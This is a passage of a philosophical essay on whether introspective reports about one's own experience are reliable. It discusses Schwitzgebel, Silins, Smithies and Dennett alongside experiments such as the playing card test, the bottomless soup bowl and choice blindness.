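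Schwitzgebel borrows a test from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person draws a playing card without looking at it and fixes their eyes on a point straight ahead. They hold the card at arm's length, just outside their field of view, and slowly move it towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how far in they have to bring the card before they can tell its colour, suit and value. Even when it is nearly at the centre, they may not know whether it is a jack or a queen.

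The test measures what people can make out, which may differ from what their experience is like. Schwitzgebel admits that the mind might fill in the rest of the scene with detail it expects, and that an unknown card and a fixed gaze would prevent this. He therefore suggests another exercise, in which people let their eyes wander over a book cover as usual but pay attention to a part they are not looking at. Most people who try this tell him that the clear area is tiny and darts about over a rather indistinct background, and that they were wrong before.

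He also explains how they went wrong. People who wonder whether the stapler looks clear will look at it and find that it does. Then they look at the pen, which also looks clear. They conclude that the whole desk looked clear all along, like a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door.

Schwitzgebel may have talked these people out of a correct opinion. He replies that they would then be wrong now, after careful reflection, so introspection would still have failed them. The reply is good if their experience did not change along with their opinion. But the evidence is informal. He does not say how many people he asked, and he hopes he has not browbeaten them.

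The philosopher Tim Bayne accepts that people make this mistake but doubts that introspection is to blame. Nobody taking the card test says that a card near the edge looks sharp. People describe their experience correctly at each moment, but go wrong when they form a belief about the whole visual field from many such experiences. We discover the mistake by trusting what they say during the test.

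Spener (2021), in *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, distinguishes introspection as our capacity to be aware of our own mental states from introspection as a method of investigating the mind that uses this capacity. Moving your eyes to each thing you ask about is a bad method of finding out how much you see clearly at once, however good the capacity is. Still, the people who described the desk thought they were reporting what they saw at that moment. They didn't know they were generalising, so they had no reason to be more careful.

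### Am I angry?

Schwitzgebel's wife sometimes remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none. He says he is usually wrong on these occasions, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

This story is weaker evidence than the desk example. Schwitzgebel's wife can see that he is scowling, but not what he feels as he stands at the sink. He might be angry, in the sense that he would snap at the next person who spoke to him, without yet feeling anything. Schwitzgebel thinks he would find plenty of angry feeling if he knew better how to look, but he doesn't say how he knows this.

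He also asks his readers whether joy is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the body or always feels the same at its core, and whether experiencing an emotion is anything more than experiencing one's own body. Few people can answer these general questions as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has.

Some of the questions may not have clear answers. Bayne suggests that the feelings that go with boredom, anxiety and irritation may overlap and mix. If so, someone who cannot decide which of them he feels may be well aware of his experience but lack a word that fits it. Similarly, someone who cannot say whether a greyish-green wall is grey or green may see it perfectly well.

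Being stumped is also different from being wrong. Schwitzgebel counts both as unreliability, since a secretary is unreliable whether he botches his work or neglects it. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* compares someone who is often stumped to a neighbour who hardly ever answers a question but is nearly always right when he does, so we can believe what he tells us. If "reliable" means that someone's judgements are mostly true, the questions about joy show a good deal of ignorance but not much unreliability.

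### Seventeen against eight

In the summer of 2002, Schwitzgebel attended a seminar for philosophers of mind that David Chalmers and David Hoy led in Santa Cruz, California. One week was mostly about what thinking is like. When you remember where you left your keys, you may picture them on the kitchen table, or silently say "that's where they are". Some philosophers believe that the experience of thinking consists only of such images and inner words, perhaps with a feeling of confidence or unease. Others believe there is also something it is like to have the thought itself.

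At the end of the week, 17 participants said that thought has an experiential character of its own, and 8 disagreed. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, only he and Spener said they didn't know.

He finds this result remarkable. The participants were experts who had just spent a week on the question and could have checked at any moment. They had no trouble agreeing that there was a table in the room. If their experiences were alike, either the 17 or the 8 were wrong about something that happened to them nearly all the time, so at least about a third of them were mistaken.

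Disagreement can reveal error even when nobody knows the right answer. If two thermometers in the same bath differ by ten degrees, at least one is faulty, whatever the water's actual temperature. Similarly, Schwitzgebel can infer error from disagreement about whether thought has a character of its own without deciding which side is right. But he must assume that the two sides really disagree, that they formed their opinions by introspection, and that their experiences do not differ in just the way their opinions do.

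### Do people's experiences differ?

Two thermometers that disagree can both be right if they are in different baths. Similarly, the 17 may have had a kind of experience that the 8 lacked, and each group may have been wrong only in assuming that everyone else was like them.

Schwitzgebel doubts that people's experiences differ as widely as their descriptions of them. Human bodies vary only within limits. Some feet are bony and others fat, but they all have bones at the heel and skin on the outside. If experiences did differ so widely, we should expect matching differences in people's eyes, abilities or behaviour. People with a wide area of clear vision, for example, ought to do much better in the playing card test.

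Some real differences in experience are hard to spot. People with synaesthesia, for example, may see colours when they hear sounds, and others would not know it from meeting them. But synaesthesia links kinds of experience that most people have anyway, whereas the philosophers in Santa Cruz disagreed about whether a whole kind of experience exists.

Another suggestion is that people's experiences are alike until they introspect. Introspection might strengthen the experience of thinking in some people and dissolve it in others, so that everyone's report is correct. Schwitzgebel points out that introspection would then tell us little about experience when we are not introspecting, which is most of the time. It would also mean that someone who changed her mind about her visual field was right both times, but failed to notice that her experience had changed in the few minutes between.

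Bayne thinks the two sides in the dispute about thought may mean different things by "experience". One side may use the word broadly enough to cover understanding a sentence, while the other uses it only for sensations and images. Schwitzgebel is less tempted by this explanation when he examines his own experience. He thinks of the Prince of Wales, sets aside any picture or words that come to mind, and asks whether there was anything else in his experience. The answer is not obvious to him, and he does not feel that his uncertainty is about what a word means.

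His puzzlement shows that the question is about more than words for him, but it doesn't show that all 25 voters understood it the same way. Bayne's explanation of the vote seems at least as good as Schwitzgebel's. It works less well for the desk example, because there one person changes her mind about a question whose meaning apparently stays the same.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that people are just as bad at judging their mental images and what they hear. He concludes that the introspection of current experience is "faulty, untrustworthy, and misleading". He allows that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour seen directly, but says that defenders of introspection who rely only on these examples are choosing unfairly easy cases.

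Bayne replies that relying only on the hard cases is equally unfair. An optician who tested people only on the bottom line of the chart would conclude that nearly everyone was blind. We need to know what makes the hard cases hard before we draw conclusions about introspection in general.

In the card test, Schwitzgebel treats a mismatch between what people say they see clearly and what they can identify as evidence against their reports. Bayne adds that a match should then count as evidence for those reports, and that matches are very common. When someone says that the card now looks sharp, she can usually identify it.

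Schwitzgebel answers that people judge the easy and hard cases in what seems to be the same way. In interviews, they are as ready to describe the clarity of their visual field as to report a pain, and nobody has found a different mechanism behind the two. Calling only the easy judgements introspective would therefore be arbitrary. That may be so, but one method can be good at some tasks and bad at others. A person can see that there is a crowd across the square without being able to see how many people are in it. The hard cases mostly ask how an experience is put together, where it fades out, or whether it includes a certain ingredient. Someone can be right that his tooth hurts without having any opinion on these questions.

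Even pain can be hard to judge. People can confuse a mild pain with an itch or a tingle, or have trouble saying exactly where it is. A football player may sincerely deny during a match that he is hurt. Schwitzgebel wonders whether some people with psychosomatic pain sincerely believe they are in pain when they are not, though he offers no evidence of this.

Some defenders of introspection claim only that it is about as good as our sense of smell. You can smell that there is coffee in the kitchen, but not how many cups. This would be good enough for many purposes, but it falls far short of the certainty Descartes hoped for.

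If people are often wrong about their experience, their confidence in it is surprising. Schwitzgebel suspects they are confident because nobody ever corrects them. A man who misjudges the height of a step will stumble, but he can believe all his life that he sees his whole desk clearly and never come to harm, because he sees any object on it well as soon as he looks at it.

### Knowing whether you are introspecting

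A person might also be wrong about *how* he knows his own mind. Silins therefore asks how often our introspective judgements are true, and how often we have actually made an introspective judgement when we think we have.

The blindfolded student who took an icicle for a razor may have misjudged a sensation of cold. Or he may have inferred from his belief about the razor that he was in pain, and wrongly thought he was introspecting.

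His fear may have made the icicle hurt, in which case he wasn't mistaken about being in pain. Silins replies that if the belief caused the pain, the belief came first and was false for at least a moment. Silins's objection fails if fear caused the belief and the pain together. But people often brace themselves for pain, at the dentist's for instance, and then find that it wasn't so bad.

Albritton's thought experiment describes a frightened man's split-second mistake, so it is not evidence of how often such mistakes happen. Silins therefore turns to a study of people eating lunch.

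### The refilling soup bowl

*Bottomless Bowls* (Wansink, Painter and North, 2005) describes an experiment in which 54 people, seated four to a table, ate tomato soup. At each table, two bowls were ordinary and two slowly refilled through tubes underneath. After twenty minutes, people with the refilling bowls had eaten 73% more soup, but they did not think they had eaten more or rate themselves as any fuller.

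| | Ordinary bowls | Refilling bowls |
|---|---|---|
| Soup eaten | 8.5 ounces | 14.7 ounces |
| Calories eaten | 155 | 268 |
| Calories they thought they had eaten | 123 | 127 |

The average fullness ratings of the two groups, on a nine-point scale, were 5.1 and 5.7, which was not a significant difference.

Silins argues that people who had eaten so much more soup must have felt fuller, so their ratings would have been clearly higher if they had judged by how they felt. They seem instead to have judged by the look of the bowl, which anyone else at the table could have seen. If so, they were not introspecting, although they would presumably have said they were. Someone who concludes that he feels full because he sees his empty plate may be making the same mistake every day.

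However, the sight of unfinished soup may have made people feel less full than they otherwise would have, in which case their ratings were correct. Silins thinks this unlikely because the difference in how much they ate was so large, while expectations usually change experience only a little. For example, in one experiment, people who adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey went slightly too far and made it bluish, apparently because they expected to see yellow.

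The study itself is also open to question. It made Wansink famous, and KPBS's *Cornell Food Researcher's Downfall Raises Larger Questions For Science* (2018) shows him demonstrating the bowl after winning an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for comical research. In 2017 critics began to find serious problems in his work. By September 2018 journals had retracted 13 of his papers, according to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*.

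In *did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed inconsistent figures in the soup paper and could not decide whether the experiment had taken place. One of his readers noticed that the study had 23 people in one group and 31 in the other, although each table had two bowls of each kind. The paper also gives the oldest participant's age as 46 in one place and 47 in another.

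Other researchers have since built the apparatus and repeated the experiment. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, by Lopez and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as a success. Lopez and colleagues analysed results from more than 450 people. Those with refilling bowls ate 32% more soup than the others, but, like Wansink, the researchers found no significant difference in how full the two groups said they were.

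So people probably do eat more from a refilling bowl, even if the 2005 result is unreliable. But the smaller figure weakens Silins's argument, which relied on the size of the effect. Someone who has eaten a third more soup may feel only slightly fuller after twenty minutes, or no fuller at all, in which case giving much the same rating is not a mistake. Silins also cites studies in which people rated their hunger the same after larger and smaller sandwiches, but these have the same problem, because nobody has a separate measure of how full the eaters felt.

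### Four pairs of stockings

Psychologists have much better evidence that people misjudge the causes of what they do. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported a series of small experiments. In the best known, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have made a difference.

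Silins points out that the 1977 paper does not report what reasons the shoppers gave, although philosophers often add that they praised the silkiness of the pair they had chosen. Some of them may have said that they picked at random. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen more, which would favour the last pair. They did not conclude that people simply like things on the right. They also admitted that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

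In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers then asked them to name a detergent, expecting the word pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

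Neither experiment shows that anyone was mistaken about their experience. A shopper could be wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings and right about how the nylon felt. Nisbett and Wilson made this distinction themselves. They thought people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements, but wrote that a person "knows what his current sensations are". Citing the stocking experiment to show that we cannot trust reports of pain therefore contradicts their own view.

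*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study does not discredit introspection, even about decisions. On this view, critics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. Silins doubts that all causes are hidden from introspection. Someone who consciously works out that it must be Thursday can tell that she reached this belief by reasoning, and nobody else can learn this the way she does. That seems right, but it applies only to conscious causes, and the order in which the shoppers looked at the stockings probably influenced them without their noticing.

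### Explaining a choice you did not make

In 2005 the Swedish psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues tested explanations of this kind. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each person saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and his colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

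Seconds after choosing, these people gave reasons for a choice they had never made, a mistake the shoppers may not have made. But they were mistaken about the recent past. They could see the photograph they were holding, and they may well have found the face attractive by the time they gave their reasons.

In 2013 the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped people recall and describe, step by step, how they had decided. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with about a third without it. The researchers concluded that we are usually unaware of how we decide but can become aware of it with guidance.

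The interviews may have worked partly by fixing the chosen face in people's memories, which would make a swap easier to spot. Detecting a swap also does not show that someone has described her decision correctly. But the improvement is large, and it suggests that people who miss a swap often had something to notice about their choice but paid too little attention to it.

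## What the demon argument shows about introspective reports

The demon could make people wrong about their own experience, and there is evidence that they are sometimes wrong about it even without a demon. A dentist still has to decide how far to trust a patient who says his tooth hurts, and that should depend on whether such mistakes are merely possible, occasional, or common.

If someone can be mistaken about having a toothache, their report of one is not certain. Descartes's meditator would therefore set it aside, but a dentist does not need certainty. If people sometimes make this mistake, they are not infallible about toothache, though they may still be right nearly every time. Asking patients would be almost useless to the dentist only if they were wrong about as often as they were right. Sceptics about introspection want to conclude that we have no *knowledge* of our own minds, which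 is much harder to show than that we can be mistaken about them.

*The Evil Demon in the Lab* sets out several arguments of this kind about whether people know *that they are introspecting*, not whether their reports are true. A man who judges from his empty plate that he feels full may be right that he feels full but wrong to think he learned this by introspection. A sceptic could use the same forms of argument against the reports themselves, but they mostly fail for the same reasons.

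### From some mistakes to no knowledge

The simplest argument runs:

1. People sometimes wrongly believe that they are introspecting.
2. If people sometimes wrongly believe this, they never know that they are introspecting.
3. So people never know that they are introspecting.

Silins accepts the first premise but rejects the second. Readers can still learn that there has been an earthquake from a newspaper that sometimes misspells names. Similarly, one student's mistake about an icicle does not stop a patient from knowing that he has a toothache.

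The sceptic can start instead from widespread error:

1. People are unreliable about whether they are introspecting.
2. If people are unreliable about this, they never know that they are introspecting.
3. So people never know that they are introspecting.

Silins doubts that anyone has established the first premise. The evidence from meals concerns only hunger and fullness, and a sceptic who relies on it has to trust that the experimenters learned a good deal from their volunteers. *Confabulation*, in which people sincerely give a made-up account of their own minds, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who is wrong about his reasons may still have introspected, just as a man who misreads a clock has still looked at it. Introspection may even involve inference. Suppose you imagine that nobody calls on your birthday, realise that you would be disappointed, and conclude that you are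 hoping for a call. You reached this conclusion by reasoning, but nobody else could have reached it in the same way.

A sceptic about the reports themselves has better evidence, because the playing card test and the vote in Santa Cruz concern what people say about their experience rather than how they found it out. But the second premise would still be false. If forgers filled a country with fake hundred-dollar bills, people there could not tell at a glance whether one was real, but they could still recognise a penny. Similarly, people who are often wrong about how much of a desk they see clearly may still know very well when they are in pain.

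### Mistakes that nobody has ruled out

The philosopher John Doris has argued that we cannot be sure anyone acts on reflection, because we can't rule out that something else explains what they do. Silins adapts his argument to introspection:

1. If a hypothesis is incompatible with my introspecting, I know that I am introspecting only if I know that the hypothesis is false.
2. There is such a hypothesis, and I do not know that it is false.
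3. So I do not know that I am introspecting.

The first premise is too strong. Silins imagines someone chewing gum that does not taste of pineapple. If the gum contained a lot of allyl hexanoate, a compound found in pineapples, it would taste of pineapple. She has never heard of allyl hexanoate, so she does not know that the gum is free of it. But she can know that her gum does not taste of pineapple.

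The sceptic can repair the premise by requiring me to rule out only hypotheses I *know* to be incompatible with my introspecting. The repaired premise is an application of closure. Silins replies that the argument now applies only to experts, because most people have never heard of the psychological hypotheses.

That is a fair answer to a sceptic who relies on technical findings, but not to the demon argument. Anyone can follow the story in which neurosurgeons suppress a person's experience of red and make the person judge that they are having it. Once I have heard the story, I know that if it is true of me now, I am wrong to think I am experiencing red.

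My judgements about my own experience are then in much the same position as my belief that I have hands. I cannot be certain that nobody is tampering with them, but I may still know that nobody is, or at least have good reason to believe it. Someone who thinks I can know that I have hands, despite the possibility of a demon who destroys bodies, needs a special reason to deny that I can know my tooth hurts.

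### Split brains

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, the half that controls speech, usually the left, lacks access to visual information that reaches only the other half. In one case, experimenters flashed the word "walk" so that only the right half of a patient's brain received it. He stood up and began to leave. When they asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke.

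The philosopher Peter Carruthers observes that such patients find their invented explanations as obvious as other people find their real ones. He infers that nobody has a reason, of a kind they could recognise, to believe that they know their own attitudes without interpreting themselves. Silins turns this into an argument about introspection in general:

1. Split-brain patients sometimes seem to themselves to be introspecting when they are not.
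2. If so, none of us has a reason we can recognise for believing that we introspect.
3. So none of us has such a reason.

The patient who mentioned the Coke might have introspected and got the wrong answer, so the first premise is open to doubt. Silins has two objections to the second premise. First, split-brain patients differ from other people in ways that may matter. If crude imitation barns fooled only people with a certain impairment, those mistakes would not give everyone else a reason to doubt that the barns they saw were real. Second, a reason can be misleading and still be a reason. If a wall looks red to me and nothing seems amiss, I have a reason to believe that it is red, and I know that I have it, even if the wall turns out to be white.

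Carruthers might answer that he means a reason that *guarantees* the truth. The patient with the Coke has no such reason, but it doesn't follow that other people lack one. Even if they do lack one, they could still have reasons as good as those a successful experiment gives for a scientific theory.

The split-brain cases support a more modest conclusion. If a false explanation can feel as obvious as a true one, feeling sure does not guarantee being right. A dentist may reasonably give some weight to a patient's confidence but should not treat it as proof.

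### Wrong answers and no answers

Schwitzgebel counts silences as well as wrong answers when he calls introspection unreliable, whereas Silins counts only wrong answers.

An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Anna and Ben are each asked the same 100 yes-or-no questions about their experience. Anna answers only the 40 she feels sure about and gets 38 right. Ben gives the same answers to those 40, but he also guesses the other 60 and gets half of those right.

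| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 38 | 68 |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 95% | 68% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 38% | 68% |

Two people can know exactly the same things about their experience and differ only in how willing they are to guess. If Anna is the less willing of the two, she looks much better than the other person when we count only mistakes, and much worse when we also count silences. Schwitzgebel suspects that whether people err or are left perplexed depends mostly on mood and caution, and he admits that a pessimistic essay on introspection encourages them to hold back.

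An interviewer who presses for an answer can therefore lead someone who doesn't know to give a wrong one. Psychologists who study perception have long known this, and Dennett (2003) notes in *Who's On First?* that since the 1960s they have used signal detection theory, which takes into account that people choose how readily to say yes.

When introspection yields no answer, that is a failure only if it should have yielded one. A program that predicts stock prices isn't faulty because it can't forecast the weather, and introspection may likewise be unsuited to finding out whether emotions are wholly bodily. Schwitzgebel replies that the basic features of experience are the proper targets of introspection, if anything is. He may expect too much of it, but people who confidently give a wrong answer to such a question have still made a mistake.

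### Why one figure says little

In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel thinks that if someone has just dropped a sixty-pound barbell on your toe and you judge that you are in pain, you are very unlikely to be wrong. He then asks readers to picture the front of their house. He asks whether the chimney stays vivid while they think about the front door, and whether every part of the image had a colour before they thought to give it one. Most people find such questions fairly hard, though they could easily answer similar questions about a book in front of them. Schwitzgebel concludes that what we know about our experience is "a tiny island" in a sea of ignorance.

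Let us call a report of the pain in the toe *vivid* and a report of how the image is put together *structural*. Suppose that 95% of vivid reports are accurate but only 50% of structural ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either. If a fraction *v* of the reports in a sample are vivid, the accuracy of the whole sample is

0.95*v* + 0.50(1 − *v*)

The result depends heavily on the mix:

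| Vivid reports | Structural reports | Expected number accurate, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 + 25 = 72.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 + 45 = 54.5 |

How accurate introspection appears depends on the questions asked, and there is no standard list of questions that everyone ought to use. A defender of introspection who mostly asks about injured toes will find it about 90% accurate, while a critic who mostly asks about imagined chimneys will find it little better than chance, though both have counted correctly.

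Even an accurate overall figure would be a poor guide to the accuracy of any one report. The first sample is 90.5% accurate overall, but a report about the chimney is as likely to be wrong as right. In the last sample, a dentist who ignored patients' reports of pain because introspection was only 54.5% accurate overall would usually be ignoring someone in pain.

A sentence can also contain both kinds of report. A patient may say that his tooth hurts and that the pain has no definite edge. If the first part is accurate 95% of the time and the second 50%, and errors in the two are independent, the whole sentence is true only 47.5% of the time. The dentist can act on the first part without settling whether the second is true.

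### The new evil demon problem

A listener wants to know how likely a report is to be true, which may be a different matter from whether the speaker is justified in believing it. In 1983 the philosophers Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised what is now called the *new evil demon problem*. They assumed that we know a good deal about the world, and asked about someone deceived by a demon.

Imagine a woman who has had all the experiences you have had, seems to remember everything you remember, and reasons exactly as you do. A demon has deceived her since birth, so almost everything she believes about the world is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives the argument as follows:

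1. The victim's beliefs are no less justified than ours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So beliefs can be justified even if the processes that produce them are unreliable.

This contradicts *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. Most philosophers who discuss the case accept the first premise because the victim considers her evidence as carefully as we do and it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong.

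Some reliabilists deny that the demon's victim is justified and say she only has an excuse, like someone who breaks a rule because of a fact he could not have known. Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, tried to explain how she could be justified. He first proposed that a process need only be reliable in *normal* worlds, those broadly as we believe ours to be. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so the victim's beliefs are justified. But clairvoyance is not, so on this proposal nobody could be justified in relying on it, even in a world where it always worked.

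Goldman later distinguished our strong justification, which comes from using reliable methods, from the weak justification of the demon's victim, who is only blameless. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour objected that she seems to be just as justified as we are. Another difficulty is that a brainwashed man may also be blameless, yet the victim's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than his.

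### The demon inside

The demon story is harder to tell about our own minds, because if you are right about your experiences and the victim is wrong about hers, your experiences must differ from hers. Silins therefore looks for cases in which someone is systematically wrong about their own mind but still seems justified.

Silins returns to René, whom a demon temporarily stops from believing what he judges. People can judge something without believing it even when there is no demon. A quiz contestant may answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then correct himself at once, because he never really believed it. Silins then supposes that the demon interferes nearly every time René makes a judgement, so René is nearly always wrong about what he believes. But it would be as irrational as before for René to deny that he believes what he judges. Silins concludes that René's beliefs about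 his own beliefs are justified even though his way of forming them is unreliable.

In Silins's other case, which concerns experience, a woman notices a bell and seems to remember hearing it before she paid attention to it. Some philosophers think that we experience only what we attend to. If they are right, she did not consciously hear the bell until she noticed it, so her apparent memory is false, and so is every other memory of this kind. But she has no reason to suspect this, and if she refused to believe her memory, she would be ignoring good evidence.

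If Silins is right, people who are deceived about their own minds can be entirely reasonable, and we cannot infer from their unreliability that they are unjustified. This matters for Schwitzgebel's argument because he often moves from calling introspection unreliable to calling it untrustworthy.

But René is wrong about a belief, and the woman is wrong about an experience she thinks she has just had. Neither is wrong about a present experience such as a toothache. The neurosurgeons' victim would be a closer case, but Silins's examples do not settle whether the victim is justified. If only the experience itself could have been her evidence, she has no evidence.

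People can also lose justification by learning more. Silins allows that the woman might lose hers once someone tells her that her memory may be an illusion. Similarly, someone may be justified in believing that he sees the whole desk clearly until he tries the playing card test, which gives him a good reason to doubt it.

A speaker's justification also does not automatically pass to a listener. If I know about René's demon, I have no reason to think René believes it is raining just because he says so, however reasonable he is. Most people who study introspective reports are in the listener's position.

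### Is the outer world better known?

In the Second Meditation, Descartes argues that he knows his own mind better than he knows any physical object. Schwitzgebel thinks Descartes "had it quite backwards". Schwitzgebel is quite sure about the stacks of paper around him, but much less sure about his visual experience of them or his feelings about the mess. A tomato stays the same while he looks at it, but his experience of it changes whenever he blinks or moves his eyes.

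He also thinks we often infer what our experience is like from what we know about the world. When he tries to describe the taste of his burrito, he can only call it "cheesy", and he suspects he says so partly because he knows there is cheese in it. He considers this a sensible strategy, since we know more about burritos than about how they taste. If our knowledge of the world had to rest on accurate judgements about experience, he says, we would be in serious trouble.

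Declan Smithies replies in *On the Unreliability of Introspection* that all this is compatible with a broadly Cartesian view. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people are often wrong about their experience, and distinguishes two kinds of error. A *brute error* is a false belief properly based on good evidence. The demon's original victim makes brute errors, because her senses present her with trees and houses. A *basing error* is a false belief that is not properly based on the evidence the person has. Descartes's madmen, who think they are made of glass, make basing errors, because their senses give them no evidence of this.

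Smithies argues that perception is open to both kinds of error but introspection only to basing errors. An illusion can give me good evidence for something false about the world because experience can misrepresent the world. On his *simple theory* of introspection, my evidence that I am in pain is the pain itself, not a representation of it, so I cannot have introspective evidence of a pain I do not have.

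On this view, the student with the icicle at his throat had justification to believe that he felt cold but failed to use it. Smithies explains Anton's syndrome, a real condition in which blind people believe they can see, in the same way. Schwitzgebel's delirious dreamer also resembles one of Descartes's madmen more than he does the demon's original victim.

Smithies can therefore accept Schwitzgebel's evidence and still say that introspection has a privilege. He distinguishes two claims:

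- I have introspective *justification to believe* that I am having a certain experience if and only if I am having it.
- I have an introspectively *justified belief* that I am having a certain experience if and only if I am having it.

Schwitzgebel's examples refute the claim about justified belief, because people often fail to form the belief their experience supports. The examples don't affect the claim about justification.

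One might object that Smithies's view implies that, in the dispute about whether we constantly feel our feet in our shoes, the side that happens to be right is better justified, even though both have done their best. Smithies replies that people may be unable to use the justification they have. One side is better justified by ideal standards, but it may be more reasonable to suspend judgement by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations.

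A reliabilist will say that if introspection is unreliable, nobody has the justification Smithies describes. He answers that reliabilism is controversial and that the new evil demon problem is a reason to reject it. Someone might also say that evidence of unreliability removes the justification introspection gave us. Smithies is inclined to think that such evidence only makes the justification harder to use.

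Silins objects to another part of Smithies's view, the claim that if I do not believe something, I have justification to believe that I don't. On this view, each time the demon interfered, René would gain justification to believe "I am judging that it is raining, but I do not believe it". After enough cases, he would have justification to conclude that his judgements systematically fail to match his beliefs. This is absurd, because the demon has left René no hint that anything is wrong. The objection concerns belief, so it does not count against the simple theory of pain and other experiences.

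If Smithies is right about those, his distinction is a good reply to someone who thinks that introspection and perception are open to exactly the same sceptical doubts. It does much less to support introspective reports, because a report expresses the belief a person has actually formed, while Smithies's privilege concerns a belief the person could have formed by using all the evidence. A person may have that evidence, fail to use it, and so give a mistaken report.

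Smithies and Schwitzgebel therefore disagree less than they appear to. Schwitzgebel is mainly concerned with how often people's judgements about experience are true, while Smithies asks what supports those judgements when people make them well. Schwitzgebel seems to be right about the structure of experience, since people know more about the shape of a tomato than about how clearly they see its edges. But he has not shown that they know the tomato's shape better than they know whether a tooth hurts, and he treats the most obvious judgements about objects and about experience as equally secure.

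Poor introspection also need not undermine our knowledge of the things we see. If seeing a tomato can itself justify me in believing that it is there, as Pryor's dogmatism implies, I do not first need a correct belief about my visual experience. Frequent errors in such beliefs would threaten our knowledge of the outer world only if we inferred it from them.

### Reports as evidence of belief

Scientists who study consciousness have to rely on introspective reports, even though philosophers disagree about whether introspection is reliable. Dennett proposes treating these reports as evidence of what people *believe* about their experience, and leaving open whether the beliefs are true. He calls this *heterophenomenology*, the study of experience as it seems to someone else.

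The researcher interprets the sounds a person makes or the buttons he presses as statements, and infers from them what he believes about his experience. She then adds whatever she can find out about his brain and surroundings, and looks for a theory that explains everything she has collected. If he says that part of his experience is impossible to describe, she records that belief too.

Dennett admits this is an odd way to treat people. If you ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that you believed it and ask what it was like to believe it.

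The philosopher Alvin Goldman objects that scientists do not behave like this, and rely heavily on what people believe about their own experience. Dennett answers with an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object from different angles. People said they rotated one of the objects in their imagination. The time they took increased steadily with the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning the image at about 60 degrees a second. Dennett points out that nobody would have needed this experiment if scientists just believed what people said. Even so, other psychologists proposed different explanations of the timings.

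Scientists check some introspective reports, just as people check witnesses whom they largely trust. David Chalmers prefers to accept a report as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, a policy that the British psychologist Max Velmans calls *critical phenomenology*. Chalmers thinks most scientists already do this. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) gives his view some support by citing a 2022 survey in which consciousness scientists placed substantially more confidence in introspective reports than in behavioural or neural measures.

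Dennett challenged both men to describe an experiment that their policy allows and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that there is none, and said that he and Dennett differ over how to interpret the results. The interpretation still matters, and neither Dennett's rule nor Chalmers's seems right for every kind of report. If 95% of vivid reports are accurate, a researcher who stays neutral about whether her volunteers are in pain is ignoring good evidence. But if only half of structural reports are accurate, she is right to stay neutral about those.

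Dennett also says that people have "total, dictatorial authority" over how things seem to them. According to *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, this is hard to reconcile with his frequent claim that people can be wrong about their experience. The two claims are consistent if "seem" expresses a judgement, because people may have final authority over what they are inclined to judge about their experience and still judge it wrongly.

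### Does this leave out the experience?

The American philosopher Joseph Levine objected in 1994 that a theory of consciousness must account for "conscious experiences themselves, not merely our verbal judgments about them". For example, a complete list of a patient's beliefs about his toothache would not include the toothache itself.

Dennett replies by considering how experiences and beliefs about them might fail to match. If you have experiences that you don't believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to a scientist, so Levine can't add them to the data. If you believe you have experiences that you don't have, scientists need to explain the belief, since there is no experience to explain.

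The reply about experiences without beliefs is too quick. The man absorbed in a quarrel has a toothache without believing he has one, but he may be holding his jaw, and he may notice the ache as soon as the quarrel ends. A scientist who suspected the man was in pain would have some evidence, though not from anything the man had said so far.

Dennett is right that a false belief about experience needs explaining, and his method is useful here because it lets a realist and an illusionist collect the same reports and argue afterwards about whether they are true. But if the patient's belief that he is in pain is true, there is an ache as well as a belief, and explaining the belief might not explain why the ache hurts. Velmans similarly objects in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* that accounts of brain and behaviour cannot fully describe the qualities people experience.

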